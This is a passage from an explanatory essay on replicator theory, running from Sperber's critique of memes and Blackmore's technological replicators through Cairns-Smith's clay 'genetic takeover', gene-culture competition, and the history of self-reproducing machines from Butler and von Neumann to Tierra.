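Dawkins assumed that brains copy memes, but the French anthropologist Dan Sperber denied that they usually do. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, Sperber (2000) pointed out that one thing can cause another very similar thing without the second inheriting the similarity from the first. For example, when one person's laugh sets off another's, the second person already knew how to laugh.

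Sperber compared two drawings, a scribble and a slightly irregular five-pointed star. If each person in a chain copies the previous person's scribble, the drawings get steadily less like the first one. The stars stay alike and even become more regular, because everyone recognises a star and relies mostly on that shared knowledge rather than on the drawing in front of them.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, found the same thing in much of ordinary learning. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she can't observe its meaning. She has to work out from a terrier and a remark about it that the word covers other dogs but not cats. A student taking notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake. An experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. When many people reconstruct what they learn in similar ways,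 culture converges on certain forms, which Claidière and his colleagues call attractors. For example, people agree fairly well about the most typical red because their eyes and brains are alike, but they agree less about crimson.

Attraction can change a culture without any selection. Suppose that 10 per cent of people who hear Burns's original line remember the longer one, that 2 per cent make the opposite mistake, and that every singer has the same number of learners. The longer line's share settles where the two flows balance, at

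0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02)

or 83 per cent, whatever it was at first. Even if singers of the original had 20 per cent more learners than the others, the longer line would still end up with half of the singers. Anyone who only counted singers would see the longer line spread, just as it did in the earlier calculation, and might wrongly conclude that it was better at getting itself copied.

Dawkins's answer to the star example was that people make copying more faithful when they correct small errors, just as they do when they divide speech into words. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose argument Blackmore adopts, distinguishes between signals that only trigger something the receiver already has, such as laughter, and signals from which the receiver uses old knowledge to extract something new, such as news. Someone listening to news already knows all the words but not what happened.

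Dawkins asked which changes to a stick insect reach the next generation, and the same question applies to the star. A wobble in one arm would not be passed on, but an extra arm might be, if people took it for a different kind of star. A drawing can therefore be a replicator with respect to its general shape but not its details. This only partly answers Sperber's objection, because selection has to accumulate small changes, and those are the ones that are lost in copying.

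Researchers still disagree about how much faithful copying matters in culture. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, thought that much of the dispute over whether transmission preserves or transforms ideas came from misunderstanding. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replied that people pass on culture chiefly through means such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be to reproduce ideas faithfully.

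### Units and fidelity

Critics also complain that nobody can say where one meme stops and the next begins. Midgley wrote that thought does not come in grains. Dawkins had raised the problem himself, asking whether a whole symphony is one meme or whether each movement, phrase or chord is a separate one. He answered that a meme, like a gene in his sense, is a unit of convenience. When a broadcasting station took a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth as its call sign, people began to copy the phrase by itself, and to that extent it was one meme.

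This is a fair answer, since biologists also work with genes that lack sharp boundaries. But it makes memes hard to count, and two researchers who divide a religion differently will get different results. They may also disagree about where memes are found. In 1976 Dawkins used "meme" for copies both in brains and on paper. In 1982 he restricted it to information in a brain and treated everything outside as the meme's product, so a computer file isn't a meme under the later definition.

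Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about how faithfully memes are copied. He had used Robert Trivers's ideas throughout the book, but had changed their emphasis and blended them with others. He suggested that the blending might be an illusion, as it is with skin colour, which many separate genes each affect a little. He also proposed to define the meme of Darwin's theory as whatever all who understand the theory have in common. That comes close to making memes faithful copies by definition, because any difference between two people's versions then falls outside the meme. The anthropologist Scott Atran argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that culture is rarely transmitted faithfully.

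Experiments with children give him better support. Researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, and included some actions that did nothing useful. When the box was opaque, both copied most of the actions. When it was transparent, so that the useless actions were obvious, the chimpanzees dropped them but the children kept copying them. In a similar comparison, none of 46 bonobos copied the useless actions. Blackmore thinks that this indiscriminate copying allowed memes to spread in our species and no other. The copying may also just help children get on with adults, but either way people can copy an action closely without seeing its point.

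Memetics, the attempt to build a science of culture on memes, never became established, and most researchers on cultural evolution now use other models. But as the anthropologist Robert Aunger noted, Dawkins introduced the meme as an example of a second replicator and did not intend to found a field. His example holds as long as some parts of culture replicate well.

### Digital files

Some parts of culture now replicate extremely well. Blackmore distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for it, as in the earlier example of a robot that builds another from stored plans. Musicians who learn by ear copy the product, including any mistakes. Someone who downloads a recording gets a copy of a stored original, so damage to one listener's copy doesn't affect anyone else's.

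A 4-megabyte song file contains 32 million binary digits. For 99 in 100 copies to be perfect, the copying process can get only about three digits wrong in every ten billion. Computers manage this by sending check digits with the data and resending whatever fails the check. They also copy without understanding, so a misspelt word stays misspelt in every copy of a file, whereas the student in the lecture would have corrected it. Blackmore (2007) described this as a change from reconstruction to blind copying.

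Sperber's objection therefore does not hold for the file itself, though it still holds for a reader's interpretation of it. Computers can copy files accurately, but a file that is always copied perfectly never varies, and a random change to a program usually does nothing or breaks it. People supply most of the variation by writing nearly all the new versions of most files, and most of the selection by deciding which versions to keep.

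### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore argues that machines are taking over variation and selection too. In *Temes* (2010), she proposed that one replicator can build on the products of another. Genes produced brains that could imitate, which made memes possible, and memes led to computers that copy digital information. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), she wrote that a new replicator has truly arrived once machines do all the copying, varying and selecting.

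She first called the new replicators "temes", for technological memes, or alternatively "tremes", for tertiary memes. She later settled on "tremes" because "temes" caused confusion. Her position on whether they exist yet has varied. After a talk at the TED conference in 2008, she wrote in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* that Earth now has three replicators, but a later version of *Gene and Meme* describes the new ones as only possibly emerging.

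The caution is justified, because few things meet her condition. A printing press copies but does not vary or select what it copies. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions to a problem, does all three, but a person chooses the problem and stops the program when the answer is good enough. Blackmore's example in 2009 was the search engine, whose results go to other programs as well as to people. The NESS (2009), a sceptics' website, accepted that machines were passing information to each other, but objected that people still provide its context and use. It also asked where exactly the line is, and whether computer viruses have crossed it.

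A replicator can depend on people. Wheat needs farmers, for example, but its genes are still replicators. A better test for a candidate replicator is whether human choices explain which versions of it spread. By that test, a computer virus that spreads against the wishes of the computers' owners is a better candidate than a search result, although programmers still write most new viruses.

In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), Ilya Nosyrev asked why stone tools, cars and books would not count too. Blackmore's condition excludes them because people design the new versions and choose among them. Hans Cees Speel doubted that there is a fundamental third layer, and his objection is harder to answer. A file is a replicator in Dawkins's sense whoever copies it. Blackmore's condition therefore measures how independent of people the file has become, which is what matters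 for succession, but not whether it is a new kind of thing.

Other critics disliked how Blackmore talked about memes. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) complained that a meme is a human behaviour turned into a thing and then named as the cause of that behaviour, and that Blackmore also gave these things drives and desires. The complaint is fair about her more dramatic passages, but it does not apply to the explanation of why people sing "for the sake of", which requires only that some sounds carry further than others.

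Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines*, a reply from August 2009, argued that digital replicators alone are not enough for evolution, because what counts is how the entire system functions, so the entire system has to reproduce. This is too strict as a condition for all evolution, since memes evolve without building brains. But people build the computers that files need, using mines, power stations and chip factories, and a file that depends on people for its next computer can't outlast them by much.

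## Genetic takeover: how one replicator could displace another

DNA may once have depended on another replicator, much as computer files now depend on people. The Glasgow chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith argued that the first genes were crystals of clay. In his theory, molecules like RNA began as useful by-products of the crystals, then became replicators themselves, and eventually no longer needed the clay. He called this kind of replacement a genetic takeover. He first suggested in 1966 that life came from crystals, according to the University of Bradford's *From crystals to cancer*, and he published the book *Genetic Takeover* in 1982.

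In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins explained the theory to general readers and then asked whether computers might one day replace DNA, as DNA had replaced clay in the theory. Two years later, Hans Moravec used Cairns-Smith's term "genetic takeover" for the same prospect.

### Why DNA may not have come first

A cell needs proteins to copy its DNA, and it needs DNA to make the proteins. Natural selection must have taken many generations to build such complicated machinery, but selection can't start until something is already leaving copies of itself.

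Cairns-Smith compared the problem to a stone arch without mortar. Nobody can build one by adding a stone at a time, because it falls down unless every stone is in place. But a builder who can also remove stones can make a solid heap, lay the arch on top and then take the heap away. DNA and protein are like the arch, and the heap is like an earlier replicator, which had to be simple enough to appear by chance and has left no trace in living things. DNA would then have appeared late, perhaps only three billion years ago, and there may have been other takeovers before it.

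### From clay to DNA

A crystal grows when atoms dissolved in water settle on its surface and fit into the pattern already there, so each layer repeats the one below. Cairns-Smith suggested a demonstration with "hypo", a chemical photographers use. If you dissolve a lot of it in very hot water, let the water cool without any dust getting in, and drop in one tiny crystal, the crystal grows and breaks up. The pieces grow too, and soon they fill the beaker.

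Dawkins then imagined a substance that can form either flat or chunky crystals. If someone added a seed of each, each would produce more of its own kind, and whichever kind grew and split faster would become more common. This is selection, but there is soon nothing left to select because there are only two kinds.

Flaws give crystals more variety. Nearly all natural crystals have places where a patch of atoms is twisted round or a row has slipped sideways. The next layer tends to repeat the flaw, and a fragment that breaks off can start a new crystal with the same flaw. A surface has room for an enormous number of patterns of flaws, so crystals could in principle store as much information as DNA, although nobody thinks they ever did.

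Selection can build something only if the flaws also affect how often crystals copy them. Dawkins gives the example of clay, which forms when minerals dissolved in water crystallize. Suppose a certain pattern of flaws makes a clay dam the stream it forms in. Shallow pools collect behind the dam, and more of the same clay settles in them. In the dry season the pools dry out, the clay cracks, and the wind carries the top layer away as dust. Some of the dust lands in other streams, where it seeds more clay with the same flaws, which dams those streams too.

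If dust from stream A started the clay in stream B, A is B's parent, and one could draw a family tree of streams. Clay with a new flaw that made it crumble more easily would send out more dust and spread the flaw to more streams. The pattern of flaws is an active replicator, and the dammed stream is its interactor. Dawkins admitted that he had made up the details as "flights of fancy" based on Cairns-Smith's idea.

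In the next stage, some crystals happen to help form organic (carbon-based) molecules that help the crystals spread. Industry already uses organic molecules to control clay. Small amounts of carboxymethyl cellulose break up the clay montmorillonite, while even smaller amounts stick its particles together, and oil drillers add tannins to mud to make it easier to drill. At this stage the organic molecules aren't replicators, because each generation of clay makes them afresh, just as each generation of spiders makes its own webs.

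Cairns-Smith thought that RNA, or something like it, was one of these tools. RNA carries a negative charge, so it would tend to coat particles of clay. If RNA helped a clay to spread, RNA that could act as a template for more RNA would have helped even more by increasing the supply. In his account, RNA therefore started to replicate because this helped the clay. But once RNA passed on its own copying errors, it could evolve in ways that did not help the clay. The new replicators were much more efficient than the crystals and eventually gave rise to the DNA system, and living things no longer needed the crystals.

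### How the theory stands as chemistry

Cairns-Smith proposed that clay itself carried inheritance, an idea Dawkins said only had a reasonable chance of being right. Many chemists accept a smaller role for clay in the origin of life. Its surface can gather organic molecules and speed up their reactions.

In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues, working with the chemist Bart Kahr, tested whether one kind of crystal can inherit flaws. They used potassium hydrogen phthalate, which has nothing to do with the early Earth but allows a clear test. Its crystals are full of screw dislocations, flaws around which the layers wind in a spiral. If these flaws run straight up through the crystal, their positions could store information like the holes in a punched card. The researchers split "mother" crystals, grew the pieces further in a solution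 with a glowing dye that showed where the flaws were, and compared the patterns in the "daughters".

The daughter crystals inherited some flaws, but they also developed so many new ones that Kahr concluded the crystals didn't copy accurately enough to pass information on. Shedding more fragments would make up for this only if the pattern were very short. Clay might copy its flaws better, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but no mineral is known to do what the theory requires.

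The later stages are also sketchy. Even *The Origin of Life*, a website that promotes a variant of the theory, says that people thought Cairns-Smith had not explained in much detail how organic material came in. This is a serious gap because the takeover happens at that stage.

The idea of a takeover doesn't depend on clay, since many biologists think that RNA carried inheritance before DNA did. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood call this the best-studied example of a change from one system of inheritance to another, and say that it probably became permanent because DNA is more stable. If so, DNA took over by lasting longer, and we shouldn't assume that the fastest copier always wins. RNA survived the takeover, and every cell still uses it to make proteins.

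A genetic takeover may preserve the information that the older replicator had accumulated, or lose it. DNA could take over RNA's information because the two have almost the same chemical alphabet. If RNA displaced clay, any information held in the clay's flaws would have been lost, because RNA could not have copied it.

### Dawkins's "Electronic Takeover"

After explaining Cairns-Smith's theory, Dawkins wrote that a new takeover might be about to start. DNA had built bodies, some bodies had evolved brains, and brains had made culture possible. Memes could now travel between brains, books and computers. Cultural evolution is many orders of magnitude faster than evolution by DNA, so if a takeover was beginning, it was "conceivable" that it would leave DNA "far behind". In that case, computers would surely lead the way.

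He then imagined intelligent computers in the distant future wondering where they came from. A robot Cairns-Smith writes a book called *Electronic Takeover*, in which the robot rediscovers the argument about the arch and concludes that computers could not have appeared by themselves and that a carbon-based form of life must have come first. Perhaps it even guesses that DNA had replaced crystals. Both clay and computer chips contain silicon, so DNA would be an interlude of about three billion years between two kinds of silicon-based life.

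Dawkins wrote immediately afterwards, "That is science fiction, and it probably sounds far-fetched." The chapter is about how much luck a theory of the origin of life may assume, and he used the robot story to introduce his argument that people are poor judges of what is too far-fetched to believe, not as a forecast. The sentence about leaving DNA behind is more serious, but in it he claims only that this could happen if a takeover has begun.

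Dawkins described a new takeover as an idea he had already speculated about in *The Selfish Gene*, which is mostly right. In 1976 he mentioned Cairns-Smith's clay crystals and wrote that DNA is in undisputed charge today unless "a new seizure of power is now just beginning". He called this a tentative suggestion and referred readers to his chapter on memes.

In 1976, however, Dawkins was discussing a different kind of takeover, the possibility that DNA had seized survival machines built by the first replicators. If memes took over in that way, human bodies would remain, and people would spend more of their lives spreading ideas and less spreading genes. In his 1986 version, the new replicators can move into computers and leave human bodies behind. Only this version leads to machines succeeding humans, and it also requires the broader sense of "meme", which includes computer files.

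### The argument in premises

Dawkins did not set out a formal argument, but the takeover of clay and the takeover by computers both seem to need five premises:

1. An established replicator makes things that help it to spread.
2. Some of these things start to leave copies of their own, with variations that the copies inherit.
3. The new replicator spreads or adapts faster than the old one.
4. Both need the same limited resources, so when one gains the other loses.
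5. The new replicator becomes able to manage without the old one.

If all five conditions are true, the old replicator will probably decline, and it may disappear. For genes and culture, the first is clearly true, since genes build the brains that people learn with. The second is true of at least some parts of culture, and the third is true of many. But in his passage Dawkins doesn't argue for the fourth, and he comes close to denying the fifth when he writes that memes can thrive "only in brains or the artificially manufactured products of brains".

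### What a doubling ratio leaves out

Most of the argument's appeal comes from the third premise. Suppose a new type starts as one in a billion and its ratio to the old type doubles in every round of copying. It is about one in a million after 10 rounds and one in a thousand after 20. After 30 rounds the two types are about equal, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, and after another 30 the old type is about one in a billion. The new type needs 750 years to catch up if a round takes 25 years, but only a month if a round takes a day.

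As long as there is room for both types, the old one can shrink to a tiny share of the total without its numbers falling. A ratio that looks alarming therefore doesn't show that the old type is in decline.

Ecologists have a simple model of competition that shows when the old type would lose out. Let *K* be the number of the old type that could live in a place by themselves, and *M* the number of the new type that could. Let *a* be the number of the old type that could have lived on what one member of the new type uses up. Once the new type has reached its limit, the old type can hold on only if

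*K* > *a* × *M*

The speed of copying doesn't appear in this condition. It only affects how soon the new type reaches its limit. If *K* and *M* are both 1,000 and *a* is 0.2, then 1,000 of the new type take up only as much room as 200 of the old, and the old type survives however fast the new type multiplies. If *a* is 1.5, they take up as much room as 1,500 of the old, and the old type dies out.

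Clay and RNA had little to compete over, because clay forms from silicic acid and metals dissolved in water, while RNA needs carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. In Cairns-Smith's theory, clay lost its role in living things, but it is still abundant today, so the theory is a poor precedent for the idea that a new replicator wipes out the old one.

Machines and people might compete more than that. Tim Tyler, a writer on memes, argued in *Memetic Takeover* that genes and memes live in the same environment and so will compete if its resources are limited. A data centre, for example, uses land, water and energy that could help to grow wheat. How much this matters depends on how many machines there are and where they get their power. In *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015), Tyler thought that many DNA-based creatures would probably survive a takeover, in nature reserves or historical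 simulations, but that it could also cause a mass extinction.

The fifth premise, that the new replicator can manage without the old one, is even more important. The Shakers' rule of celibacy depended on converts from outside, but a custom that everyone adopted would have no outsiders to recruit. If such a custom led each couple to have one child instead of two, 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, and the custom would die out with them.

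Tyler compared the present combination of brains and computers to a horse and cart, which is half organic and half machine. However much a cart improves, it can't replace the horse that pulls it, but the motor car could because it had an engine.

### Is culture taking over from genes?

Humans inherit both genes and culture, so they are the obvious place to look for a takeover in progress. Timothy Waring, an economist at the University of Maine, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist there, think one may be under way. In their 2021 review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, they found that culture appears to have more potential for adaptation than genes do. They went further in a September 2025 paper in *BioScience*, where they argued that inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture.

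Waring and Wood compare the two systems with an equation that breeders use to predict how quickly selection will change a trait:

change per year = *h*² × *S* ÷ *G*

Here *h*² is heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from what they inherited. *S* is how far selection shifts the trait in one generation before imperfect inheritance reduces the effect, and *G* is the length of a generation in years. For example, a genetic trait with an *h*² of 0.4, an *S* of 5 units and a *G* of 25 years would change by 0.08 units a year. A cultural trait with an *h*² of only 0.1 and an *S* of 2 units would change by 0.2 units a year if people passed it on after a year. Culture can therefore adapt faster than genes even when it is passed on much less accurately.

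Waring and Wood describe three stages. First, genes evolve that make people better at learning from each other. Then genes and culture change together. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among people who had begun to keep dairy animals. In the third stage, culture solves problems before genes have time to respond. Glasses correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died in childbirth, so there is less selection on the genes involved. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered this stage but are still a long way from its end.

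They make a good case that culture adapts faster, but a weaker one that it is replacing genes. One of their measures of the shift is culture's share of the differences between people:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *G*)

In this formula, *C* is the amount of variation that culture explains and *G* the amount that genes explain. But genes can be necessary for a trait even when they explain little of the variation in it. Nobody would have lungs without genes, yet genes explain hardly any of the variation in how many lungs people have, because almost everyone is born with two. If all people were genetically identical, *G* would be zero and culture's share would be 100 per cent, but DNA would still build every human body.

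The caesarean example has a similar problem. Waring and Wood point out that being born by caesarean makes a daughter more likely to need one herself. So people's genes are coming to depend more on hospitals. A takeover by computers would instead require culture to depend less on the bodies that genes build.

If the shift Waring and Wood describe were ever completed, groups would control reproduction and evolve mainly by cultural change. This does not look like succession, because the groups would still consist of people. According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, they warn against treating cultural evolution as progress or as inevitable. They also say their theory is testable and plan to collect long-term data on it.

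### Can genes keep culture on a leash?

Other researchers deny that culture can ever break free of genes. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, studied the question with the Price equation, which divides a change in the average of any trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance:

change in average = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] ÷ average *w*

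In this equation *z* is the value of an individual's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. The first term, a covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average effect of offspring differing from their parents.

In the example of the two parents of sizes 0.75 and 1, with three and four offspring, the selection term is 0.0625 and the inheritance term is −0.05. Adding them and dividing by 3.5, the average number of offspring, gives about 0.004, which is the rise in average size from 0.875 to 0.879. Selection alone would have raised the average size by about 0.018, but loose inheritance cancelled most of that.

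The equation works for culture too if we count the people who learn from a person as his "offspring". Everyone then has a cultural fitness as well as a genetic one, and the two can be very different. For example, a celibate priest with many followers has high cultural fitness but a genetic fitness of zero.

El Mouden and colleagues accept that genetic and cultural fitness are distinct. But they argue that if culture spreads habits that reduce people's genetic fitness, selection will favour genes that make people more careful about what they learn. They conclude that culture can't become completely autonomous, and agree with Lumsden and Wilson that genes keep it on a leash. Waring and Wood think this description fits only the first of their three stages.

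The mechanism is plausible, but it would be slow. Suppose people who follow a custom have one surviving child instead of two, and that 30 per cent of people who copy freely take up the custom, but only 10 per cent of more careful learners do. Free copiers then average 1.7 children and careful learners 1.9. If one person in a thousand starts out as a careful learner and children inherit their parents' way of learning, careful learners will make up half the population after about 62 generations, or about 1,500 years. The custom could have come and gone many times by then. Careful learners may also miss out on useful things that others learn, which would slow the process further or stop it.

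Tyler rejected the argument in a scathing blog post in September 2014. He wrote that selection presumably acted against dodos being wiped out, but they still went extinct. He added that parasites can destroy their hosts, citing evidence that avian malaria and bird pox drove many of Hawaii's native birds to extinction in the late nineteenth century. A parasite is more likely to wipe out a host species if it can also live in others, because it can then survive the loss of that host.

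Tyler was right that selection against an outcome doesn't guarantee its prevention. But his examples don't show that culture has already escaped genetic control, because most of it still has only one host, the human mind. The argument from the Price equation is reasonable for ideas that spread through human minds, since genes influence how those minds learn. It doesn't cover ideas that machines copy, because genetic selection on people can't directly change how a computer copies a file. Tyler therefore thought the danger would start when memes could reproduce through networked machines without human help. The machines would be a second host only if they could also build and repair themselves.

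## Machines that make copies of themselves

Computer files could outlast people only if machines could build more machines to run the files. People imagined such machines more than a century before Dawkins wrote about replicators.

### Butler and other early visions

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever. He described watches as the small descendants of bulky thirteenth-century clocks, and thought clocks might one day go extinct like the ancient reptiles. He asked what kind of creature would follow man as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

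Butler himself saw the main difficulty, which was that machines depended on people. He wrote that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People also had to feed machines, mend them and produce their young. He therefore expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, at least until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine immediately. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or to make fun of him.

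In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler suggested that machines might reproduce as a whole society rather than one by one, much as some plants reproduce with the help of bees. Other machines had already made nearly every machine. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, the economist Alfred Marshall came closer to Darwin's theory in about 1867. In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club, unpublished until 1994, Marshall described a machine that could learn, then imagined it making others like itself with slight accidental differences. The ones best at getting fuel would run longest, so natural selection would favor them.

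In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but the formula for their living material is kept in a safe. When they rebel, the last humans try to use the formula to bargain, because the robots will die out without it. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with 20,000 to 30,000 inhabitants. The globes would build new globes and compete for sunlight and asteroids, and the competition would eventually push some of them out of the solar system. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter by Taylor and Dorin, describes both works and S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), in which machines design their own offspring and humans die out.

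None of these writers explained how a machine could build something as complicated as itself, or how an accidental change in one machine would reappear in its offspring. Marshall assumed that such changes would reappear. Watches inherited from clocks only in the sense that watchmakers had learned from clockmakers.

### Von Neumann's scheme

People commonly gave two reasons for thinking that a machine could never copy itself. The first was that machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. A car factory makes cars, for example, but cars can't make a car factory. The second was that self-copying would lead to an infinite regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself must contain a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it has to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath,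 1982) includes the regress in a list of such objections.

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in a lecture of 1948. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. A machine in the reservoir has three components:

- A is a constructor. If it is given a description of any machine, it collects the parts and builds that machine.
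- B is a copier. It makes a second copy of any description, without using what the description is about.
- C is a controller. It makes A build the machine, makes B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and sets it loose.

Von Neumann called the three together D. If D holds a description of some other machine, it builds that machine. But suppose it holds a description of D itself, written here as I(D). Then A builds another D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy into the new D. The result is the same as the original:

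D + I(D) → D + I(D), and a second D + I(D)

There is no regress because I(D) describes only D, not itself. Workers could copy a workshop in the same way if it had a photocopier and a set of plans for the workshop. They would follow the plans to build a second workshop, including a second photocopier, then photocopy the plans and leave the copy in the new building. Because the workers photocopy the plans, the plans don't need to include a picture of themselves.

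The design depends on using the description twice, with A following it as instructions and B copying it as text. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. He thought real genes were probably less complete, giving only "general pointers, general cues".

### How changes are inherited

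Like the robot built from stored plans, D's offspring inherits errors in the description but not damage to D's body. If an accident alters the description, B copies the altered version and A builds a body to match. The offspring has the change in both its body and its description, so it can pass the change on.

Most such changes would be fatal, because a random error in the part of the description that specifies A, B or C would usually produce a machine that couldn't reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a fourth component, F, which can be any device that reproduction does not require. The description is now I(D + F), and the machine copies itself, including F. If an error changes F slightly, the offspring have the new device and can still reproduce. If 900 of the 1,000 instructions in a description specified D and 100 specified F, about one random error in ten would fall in the part for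 F.

This also shows how machines could become more complicated over the generations. A can build anything that its parts and its language allow, so a longer description produces a more elaborate machine without any improvement in A. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the minimum would be millions of parts.

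His argument shows only that complexity can grow. He gave no reason to expect that random errors would produce useful devices, or that selection would favour complicated machines over simpler ones. A machine that lost F would have less to build, so it might well multiply faster.

### Which part is the replicator?

In Dawkins's terms, the description is the replicator in this scheme, and D is the vehicle that carries it. This depends on how von Neumann arranged the copying. In the 1970s Richard Laing designed a simple automaton that reproduces by inspecting its own body and building what it finds. If such a machine's arm got bent, its offspring could have bent arms too, so the body would be a replicator. Inheritance would be Lamarckian, meaning that machines would pass on acquired injuries as well as improvements.

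Von Neumann assumed that his machine would have the parts it needed, set aside fuel and energy, and gave the machine no way to repair itself. Griesemer found the same weakness in abstract theories of genes. Von Neumann also worked out a more rigorous version on an endless grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine on this grid needs no supply of parts, because it builds a new part by changing the state of a blank square. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter by Taylor and Dorin, one machine with its description takes up about 200,000 squares. No computer of the 1950s could have run it. The first working implementation, with some simplifications, came in 1995, when Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* added a copying mechanism to the universal constructor.

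### Three kinds of self-reproducing machine

In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin sort these machines by what people want from them. A standard-replicator can build a faithful copy of itself. An evo-replicator's descendants can also vary and evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator can make a wide range of other products as well as copies of itself. All three terms use "replicator" in the engineers' sense. A machine can be more than one kind, and they class von Neumann's design as an evo-maker-replicator.

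The British geneticist Lionel Penrose built some of the simplest standard-replicators in the 1950s. He cut two types of wooden block, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, they bumped into one another but never joined. But if he first put in a joined A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that hit it so that they hooked together as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. Each pair is also a replicator in Dawkins's sense, since its arrangement causes the same arrangement in the next pair. With only two possible forms, though, selection would soon stop producing change, as with Dawkins's flat and chunky crystals. Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves somewhat as DNA does, and he argued that such chains could mutate and evolve.

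People who wanted maker-replicators hoped to get rich from exponential growth. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would gather materials from air, water and soil, use sunlight to turn them into copies of themselves, and provide a harvest for their owners. He thought the first might take five to ten years and cost $50 to $70 million if all went well, but nobody has built one. Moore also advised against letting the machines evolve, in case they acquired undesirable characteristics.

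The most detailed plan for a maker-replicator came from a NASA summer study in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath's report describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and use only local materials. The seed would include 12 tons of robots for paving the site, 4.4 tons for mining and 4 tons for assembly, and it was meant to duplicate itself in a year. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose 100 tons partly because it was about four times the mass of an Apollo lunar module, which made it a believable load for NASA to launch. If every factory built another each year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, totaling about 102,000 tons.

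The team's main worry was closure, the engineering term for a factory's ability to make every material, part and tool it needs. Even a small gap in closure matters as the factories multiply. Suppose a factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass and has to import the rest, such as computer chips, from Earth. The first copy needs only 4 tons of imports, but the 512 new factories in the tenth year would need 2,048 tons, more than twenty times the weight of the original seed. The factories could multiply only as fast as people sent them these imports.

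The lunar factory was not meant to be an evo-replicator, because engineers on Earth would design any differences between new factories and old ones. Freitas and Merkle add that Earth could also supply much of the information needed for replication. If each new factory were built from plans held in Houston rather than copied from an earlier factory, the factories would have no line of descent. NASA did not take the project further.

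A computer virus usually fits the definition of a standard-replicator, because it is a program that makes faithful copies of itself. Some viruses encrypt each copy with a new key to get past antivirus software, but the underlying program stays the same, so the changes do not accumulate. Taylor and Dorin mention viruses when they warn about the dangers of evo-replicators in software, but so far programmers have produced most of the improvements in viruses. For example, the worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 overloaded computers across the early internet by infecting the same ones repeatedly. Morris had programmed it to ignore evidence of an earlier infection one time in seven, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking that evidence.

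### Evolution in software

Real evo-replicators exist in software, and the first appeared a few years after von Neumann's lecture. In 1953 the Norwegian-Italian scientist Nils Aall Barricelli used one of the earliest computers, at Princeton, to simulate a strip of squares that held numbers. Under his simplest rules, which he had first tried by hand, a number copied itself some distance to the left or right, and when two copies collided, they produced a different number. The numbers reproduced, mutated and adapted, but Barricelli pointed out that they would never become anything more than numbers. He then changed the rules so that numbers could reproduce only with one another's help, and both groups of cooperating numbers and parasites appeared.

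The ecologist Thomas Ray made this kind of work popular with Tierra, a system he started running around 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions and placed it in a block of computer memory set aside for it. The program found its own beginning and end by looking for marker patterns, reserved a free space of the same length, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and then started the copy as a separate program. Ray added random errors, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mostly the oldest programs. He set no goal for the programs, but those that were copied more often before deletion became more common.

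Before long a program of only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the part that does the copying, so it couldn't reproduce alone. But when it searched for the marker at the start of the copying instructions, it found one in a neighbour and ran the neighbour's instructions to copy itself. *More Recent Developments*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on work since the 1960s, says such parasites "hijacked" the code of others. They were shorter, so they took less time to copy, but they needed enough hosts nearby. Resistant hosts evolved, and so did programs that made parasites copy them.

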